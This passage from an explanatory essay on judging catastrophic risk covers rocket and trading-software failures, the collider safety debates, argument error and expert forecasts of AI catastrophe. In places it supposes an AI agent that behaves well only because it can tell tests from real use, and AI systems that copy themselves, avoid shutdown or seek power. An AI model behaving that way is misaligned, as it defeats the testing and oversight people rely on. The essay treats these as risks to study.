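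The estimates were much less accurate for costly accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* finds that this kind of analysis underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about a hundred. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found the method too optimistic. One likely reason is that analysts can include only the accident sequences they have thought of, which is also the problem with fault trees.

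The record also partly supports sceptics. The core-melt estimate was wrong by a factor of ten at most, even though the people who made it had never seen a meltdown. Core damage also rarely led to mass deaths. At Three Mile Island the containment building held, and radiation from the accident killed few people, if any. A similar correction to the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe would matter a great deal if experts put that risk at 1%, but a risk of one in a billion would remain tiny.

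### How a small bug becomes a large loss

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, on which it had worked well. One routine kept running after lift-off, though it no longer did anything useful. It converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the guidance computer shut down. The backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The flight computer then interpreted an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply to one side.

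The rocket and its four scientific satellites were worth about $370 million, but nobody was hurt. The rocket had no crew and carried explosives to destroy itself if it broke up or went off course, and people had cleared the area. The launch agency had expected that some rocket would fail for some reason, so it took precautions that worked even though nobody knew about the bug.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had fewer barriers. In the summer of 2012 it installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old routine, and the eighth server still had that routine. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders over and over because it no longer recorded that it had filled them. Staff misunderstood the problem and removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then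 behaved the same way. The firm made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Staff eventually stopped the system, and investors rescued Knight within days. The firm bore most of the loss because it had traded with its own money, and the wider market kept working.

Hardly anyone could have described either failure in advance, but the possible extent of the damage was easier to foresee. It depended on what the software controlled, how fast it acted, and whether something independent could stop it. The agent in the hospital example could affect much more than Knight's servers could. But many small bugs only cause a crash that someone fixes by restarting a computer. These two failures are famous because the losses were large, so they can't show how often a small bug grows into a disaster.

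### Are some accidents inevitable?

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a control room light led operators to think it had closed, so they reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

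Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into a system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. His theory fits the hospital example well, because the agent connects sites that used to be separate and acts faster than people can check.

The rival high reliability theorists studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Jones describes how the two theories divided opinion about the space shuttle. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 blamed a safety system that should have prevented the accident, whereas Perrow's theory implies that a vehicle of that design would keep having accidents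 at about the historical rate.

Commercial aviation is hard to reconcile with Perrow's theory. It is complex and often tightly coupled, yet Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, estimates that it has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Perrow called accidents in such systems inevitable but gave no rate, so they could happen once a year or once in a million years. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that few disasters fit his description. Perrow agreed that many famous ones, including Challenger, had more ordinary causes. But when the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons in 1993, he expected to find support for the high reliability theorists and instead found many close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better.

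Challenger is also a poor example of a disaster that nobody could describe in advance. Price recounts that engineers at the company that made the boosters warned of a catastrophic seal failure six months before the launch, and that they spent hours the day before arguing against launching in the cold. Sceptics can fairly ask why, if an AI catastrophe is coming, nobody can point to a comparable fault in AI. But no warning that identified the fault reached the people in charge before the Ariane 5 and Knight Capital failures, so the lack of such a warning about AI is only moderate evidence of safety.

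### How often warnings prove wrong

A list of disasters leaves out the warnings about harms that did not happen. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating new pathogens, but decades of such work have not produced the epidemic they worried about. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

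Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Jones reports that a NASA analysis gave the Apollo Moon programme less than a 5% chance of success. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven returned. The analysis may have been wrong, but Jones credits the success largely to the extreme care people took because they knew the danger. NASA's administrator stopped the risk analyses because he feared the numbers would harm the programme, and Jones traces the space shuttle's dangerous design to that decision.

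The best-known attempt to count false alarms is a 2007 review by Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which governments had allegedly regulated a health or environmental risk that was minor or did not exist. They found 88 cases but judged only four to be false alarms: a corn disease, the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers. In many of the others, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or nobody had regulated the risk.

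This is a good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, but it doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The 88 cases were ones that critics had complained about, not a sample of all warnings. The review also excluded alarms that governments ignored, which may include many of the least credible ones. It did not count unsettled cases as false, although some of those dangers may turn out not to exist. Most of the cases concerned chemicals, food and disease, which are a questionable comparison for autonomous AI systems.

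Nobody has a reliable figure for how often warnings of mass death from a new technology turn out to be false. If one in 50 had proved correct, a new warning would start with a 2% probability of being correct. Evidence ten times as likely if the danger were real than if it were not would raise that to about 17%. So a poor record is a good reason to start with a low probability, but not to ignore how the new warning differs from earlier ones.

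### What humanity's survival shows

Every past warning of imminent human extinction has been wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be here to record it. The same problem affects our longest record of survival, the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%. They concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century.

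Their bound doesn't cover dangers that our ancestors never faced, as they point out. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without causing extinction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 4% on the annual extinction risk. That limit is far higher than most people would guess the risk to be, because the record is too short to support a lower one. AI agents with broad access to infrastructure have an even shorter record.

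Researchers also disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that an "anthropic shadow" hides some risks. People can only look back on a history that allowed them to exist, so they will find fewer recent catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. The philosopher Teruji Thomas counters that our existence is itself part of the evidence and is less likely if the risks are high.

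Russian roulette illustrates the disagreement. Someone pulls the trigger ten times, spinning the cylinder each time, with a gun that is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers. With a bullet in the gun, the chance of surviving is about 16%, so a survivor should be about 86% confident that the gun is empty, even though they could not have observed their own death. But if 10,000 people play with identical guns, a journalist who interviews only survivors will find someone to interview whether the guns are loaded or not. Meeting a survivor is therefore no evidence either way. Those who believe in the shadow think our position is roughly the journalist's, while Thomas's argument implies that it is closer to the player's.

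Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought survivorship bias was unlikely to affect their bound much, partly because the bound agrees with other evidence, such as the extinction rates of other mammals. The problem almost disappears for smaller catastrophes, since an AI accident that killed a million people would have left billions of others to notice it.

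## When the argument for safety may itself be wrong

No new technology has a record long enough to show directly that its chance of causing a catastrophe is only one in a billion. Anyone who gives such a figure has reached it by an argument. Argument error is the chance that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is flawed.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or flawed, so

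P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A researcher who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe has found only P(X given A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the researcher's estimate. This added risk would remain even if the researcher had concluded that catastrophe was impossible.

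### Where arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory (the general principles), a model (the way someone applies those principles to the case) and a calculation. If mistakes in the calculation are unrelated to the rest,

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculation correct).

With chances of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the argument has about a 98% chance of being sound.

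Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

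These figures show that careful people make mistakes, but none of them measures how often risk assessments fail. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying. Someone who counts such slips as flaws must use a higher P(not A) but a lower P(X given not A), because these slips rarely change an argument's conclusion.

Longer arguments have more chances for mistakes. In 1999 three physicists studied whether a collider at Brookhaven might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into strange matter. They put the risk below 2 in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues say their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%.

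People can also misread a correct result. As Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the same physicists wrote that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But a risk at that limit, 2 in a billion a year, would add up to one expected destruction of the Earth over that time.

### Two nuclear calculations

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb could start a chain reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. Kent describes an analysis by Emil Konopinski and colleagues, who used well-established physics to argue that it could not. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they recommended further work. Neither the test nor the hundreds of later nuclear explosions in the air ignited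 the atmosphere.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the analysis that could have produced such a number. The physicist Hans Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

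On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues treat this as a failed model because the designers understood the theory but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached other islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

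An overlooked reaction could have caused an error in either calculation. But Konopinski and colleagues had to show only that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so their conclusion could still be right despite some errors. The designers of Castle Bravo needed a figure for the yield, and missing any source of energy would make that figure too low.

### The collider safety reports

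The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which the physics laboratory CERN makes protons collide at record energies. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. The law professor Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces how the official reasons for confidence changed:

- In 1999, physicists assessing the Brookhaven collider said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space has extra dimensions.
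- In 2003, a CERN panel said that any black holes would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has ever observed. The next year William Unruh, a physicist whose work had supported the theory, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes do this.
- In 2008, CERN turned to evidence from the stars.

Johnson thinks the theory was changing too fast to be a firm basis for judging the risk. Only the 1999 argument failed, so the record is a little better than it looks. Unruh told a reporter that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

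The 2008 argument begins with cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth at very high speed. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays have already produced as many collisions at or above the LHC's energy as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would, without destroying the Earth.

The cosmic-ray argument for collider safety has two problems. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The other problem is survivorship bias. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to correct for this in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* by using the date when the Earth formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year. Kent (2005) replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot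 generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the correction contained a fundamental error. If planets face a constant risk of destruction after they form, we can't infer the size of that risk from the date when one formed.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, avoided both problems with an argument in layers:

- Black holes this small should evaporate almost instantly.
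- If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, because the known way of losing it relies on similar quantum physics. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, so its survival shows that they are harmless.
- If they were somehow both stable and uncharged, they would either take billions of years to grow or would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and astronomers can see some that are over a billion years old.

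Separate arguments help because all of them must fail before there is any danger. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance of a mistake that affects all three, such as a wrong assumption about gravity at tiny distances, the chance that all three fail is at least 0.1%. Giddings and Mangano relied less on such assumptions by showing that a black hole's growth depends mainly on its pull at larger distances, where the physics is well tested.

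The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs. According to Johnson, they replied to Plaga's other main argument but not to this one.

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely disaster would have to be, if the safety argument was flawed, to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantial argument. But a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right size, and black holes that lost their charge without evaporating. Someone who gave these conditions chances of 10% and 1%, even after learning of a flaw, would put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, which is below the limit.

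### What a court could ask

Opponents of the collider went to court in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, and to the European Court of Human Rights. When Johnson wrote in 2009, none had obtained a ruling on whether it was safe. A judge can't check the physics, and in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson adds that nearly all the experts who could check it have some connection to the laboratory. He suggests that courts examine things they can understand:

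- how new the theory is, and how quickly it is changing;
- how complicated the argument is, and how easily a slip could get into it;
- whether group loyalties or habits of thought discourage doubt;
- whether the people who assessed the risk have a stake in the answer.

CERN does not do well on these questions. Most of the scientists who wrote its 2008 report worked there, and one of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". The conclusion was also worded more confidently as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the report said "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee called the report "proof". Even so, Johnson took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

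These questions help a judge estimate P(not A), but people with a stake in an answer can still be right. The judge would also need to ask what else must be true for a flaw to lead to disaster. One way to find out is to pay people to attack the argument. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, an earlier paper on the Brookhaven collider, called for a devil's advocate of this kind, and Ord and colleagues recommend a team whose job is to show there is a risk.

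### When an AI system has passed its tests

Suppose a developer tests a maintenance agent on 10,000 simulated hospital tasks and sees no dangerous action. By the rule of three, this result alone rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. The developer adds assumptions about how rarely a failure would spread and concludes that the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe next year.

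The theory here is that the agent will behave in real hospitals as it did in the tests, which may be false if it can tell the two apart. The model could fail because the simulated hospital never loses power, so an agent that deletes the emergency logins still passes. This would be the same kind of mistake as leaving out the lithium-7 reaction. The calculation could fail because a bug makes the scoring program count crashes as passes.

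Nobody has measured how often such arguments fail, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose the argument has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the agent has administrator rights over several hundred hospitals, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw might be one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure of one in a million. If the agent can only draft instructions for a person to approve, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw might be one in a billion, and the total risk stays at about the developer's figure. The tests are equally unreliable in both cases, so the developer can greatly reduce the risk by restricting the agent's access, without improving the tests.

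AI developers have no equivalent of the white dwarfs, because their experiment has not already happened in nature. They can still add safeguards that do not depend on the tests, such as backups the agent can't reach or a limit on how many sites it can change in an hour. A second AI system that checks the agent's work adds less protection if it is a copy of the same model, because it has the same faults. In some industries, the law requires companies to set out their argument for safety in a document called a safety case.

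A safety argument about one system may not apply to the next. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. A developer who replaces the model behind an agent has at least as much reason to redo the agent's safety analysis.

### Arguments for a very high risk

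Ord and colleagues note that allowing for a flawed argument lowers very high risk estimates, just as it raises very low ones. Suppose an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's implies a 99% chance of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. If there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, the total is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 71%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 29%. Anyone who believes the argument and questions a developer's one-in-a-million risk estimate on these grounds has to accept the same correction to their own estimate.

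The correction doesn't necessarily make the risk small. A sceptic who thinks the argument is 10% likely to be sound, and puts the risk at 1% otherwise, should still put the overall risk at about 11%. To get close to 1%, the sceptic must put the chance that the argument is sound far below 1%. That can be reasonable, given the poor record of such warnings, but it requires strong objections to this warning or a good reason to class it with the others.

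Argument error matters much less for moderate estimates. If someone puts the risk at 5%, and would still put it at about 5% after finding a flaw in their reasoning, the formula still gives about 5%.

### Does this make everything look dangerous?

The formula might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer this objection much as Hansson answers mere possibility arguments. They say that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. One physicist raised a similar objection about the LHC, joking that quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance that it will produce dragons that eat us. Johnson calls the dragons a straw man, because the collider's critics were worried about black holes, which it might make according to published theories.

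People have dropped countless pencils without disaster, so even if someone found a mistake in a proof that pencils are safe, P(X given not A) would be practically zero. In general, this probability depends on what we would still know without the argument: whether there is a plausible way for the harm to happen, how similar things have behaved, and what else would stop the damage.

If the safety argument for a new passenger aircraft is wrong, for example, similar aircraft still have a good record, and a crash would kill at most a few hundred people on board. An agent that runs hundreds of hospitals has almost no record, and there is a plausible way for it to cause the harm. The probability of that harm if the safety argument is wrong, P(X given not A), therefore depends mostly on whether the hospitals can keep working when the agent fails. The hospitals can test this by switching the agent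 off for a day.

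## What expert forecasts of AI catastrophe are worth

Someone who can't judge whether an argument about AI is flawed might ask people who know more about AI, or people who are unusually good at predicting things. The two groups gave very different answers in the first large study that included both.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, who had earned that label through unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning.

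Tournaments normally reward the most accurate forecasters, but nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had also warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that short-range events that can stand in for long-range ones are hard to find. In the tournament described in *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was therefore for other things, such as persuading other participants or predicting smaller events like a limited nuclear exchange.

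For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave their own forecast and also guessed what the experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses scored best. The method assumes that careful people tend to end up near the truth, so the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right one. It is less convincing when there is little evidence, because someone can then score well just by knowing the group's opinions.

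The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the experts' figure comes from only 29 people. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and a quarter at 0.25% or less.

The participants argued about many of the same points as Pinker and Alexander, including whether people would let AI run critical systems. Those who gave low estimates also said that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Those who gave high estimates replied that a system might need to succeed only once.

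Neither side persuaded the other much in four months, despite financial incentives to do so. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by events. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation but also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet. Some participants attributed the lack of persuasion to being tired by the time the two groups met and being able to exchange only written comments, which is a simpler explanation.

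The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The estimate was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. If people with this skill also tend to forecast more accurately, that is a reason to prefer the lower figures. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

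The choice of experts matters too. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The wording of a question can matter even more. Among members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, but nobody has measured it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and selection among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

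### How the early forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the year it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

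If these four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they all happened because language models improved faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

The experts may also just expect rapid change in their own fields. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 tonnes, and the median climate expert 600,000. Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field.

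Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The "no change" rule would also score well on questions about catastrophe every year until the first one happened.

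The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. On this evidence, neither the sceptics nor the people who are worried can claim to be better forecasters.

Since then, forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in spring 2026 how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end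 of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, but this explains only part of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement must be about what such systems would do and how people would respond.

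### A search for questions that would settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, talked on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

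At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, these figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

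The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

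An example with invented numbers shows why answering even a good question may narrow disagreement so little. Suppose a concerned person's estimate is 25%, and would rise to 27% if the testers found these abilities and fall to 17% if they did not. A sceptic's estimate is 1%, and would rise to 3% or fall to 0.5%. If the testers find the abilities, both estimates rise by two points and the gap remains 24 points. If they don't, the gap narrows to 16.5 points.

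Demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, or new lethal technologies, would sway the sceptics most, while progress in making AI systems pursue the right goals would most sway the concerned participants. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for other species.

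The concerned participants and the sceptics agreed much more about the distant future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A sceptic who expects the danger to arrive centuries from now has a reason to wait for better evidence before supporting costly precautions.

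The project's narrow definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which people survive comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI. One reader whose views were otherwise close to the concerned group's thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

The disagreement may not matter for some decisions. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

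### What forecasters expect now

The institute now runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel began with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

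The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the latest survey results on catastrophe, collected in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster was slightly more pessimistic, at 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

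Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The infrastructure errors resemble the hospital example, and their ranking shows that many forecasters think they can foresee the general kind of accident.

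But the question's wording limits what the 62% shows. Each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed more than 50 people, so a single airliner crash caused by AI would count. So would a very expensive failure that killed nobody, or an attack by criminals who used AI as a tool. The question does not require that the AI system act autonomously or that people lose control of it. Someone could agree with the 62% and still think that an accident with mass deaths is extremely unlikely.

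The survey also asked about a much larger catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute asked experts to suppose either that AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030 (slow progress) or that by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress). The 2022 tournament used the same threshold for deaths, so the median forecasts can be set side by side:

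| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the panel's experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2050 estimate is less than half what AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has since progressed faster than people expected. The estimate most likely fell because the institute asked different experts, which suggests that the choice of experts can affect a forecast more than several years of news about AI.

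In 2025 the panel's average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two claims differ because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives no chance to a majority choosing it.

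Other surveys give very different figures. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That study defined catastrophe differently, so its figures don't contradict the panel's 0.3%, though they appear to when the definitions are left out.

The forecasts that best match the worry about an unforeseen bug come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. In October 2025, its users gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or cause $200 billion in damage before 2032. The panel's answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, even counting deliberate attacks. Any event that met the Metaculus threshold would almost certainly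 meet the panel's, so the two groups must disagree substantially about the next few years.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates of existential risk. They say policymakers treat a number as the result of a method when it may be only a guess. They don't object to forecasting as research.

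Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no useful reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. There is also no good theory from which to calculate the risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand how frequency depends on size. Some researchers have similarly estimated when AI might match humans by comparing its computing power with the brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates. The comparison with the brain also doesn't address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

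Forecasters are left with their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer. One reason was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Harford similarly complains that people who struggle to keep so many considerations in mind make up a number instead.

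Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In most fields, events would eventually expose a shared bias. If election forecasters always favoured the party in power, people would notice after a few elections.

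Trained forecasters have often done better than specialists, which is a reason to trust superforecasters over AI experts if one has to choose. The tournament's results on AI progress weaken this argument but don't reverse it, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster?

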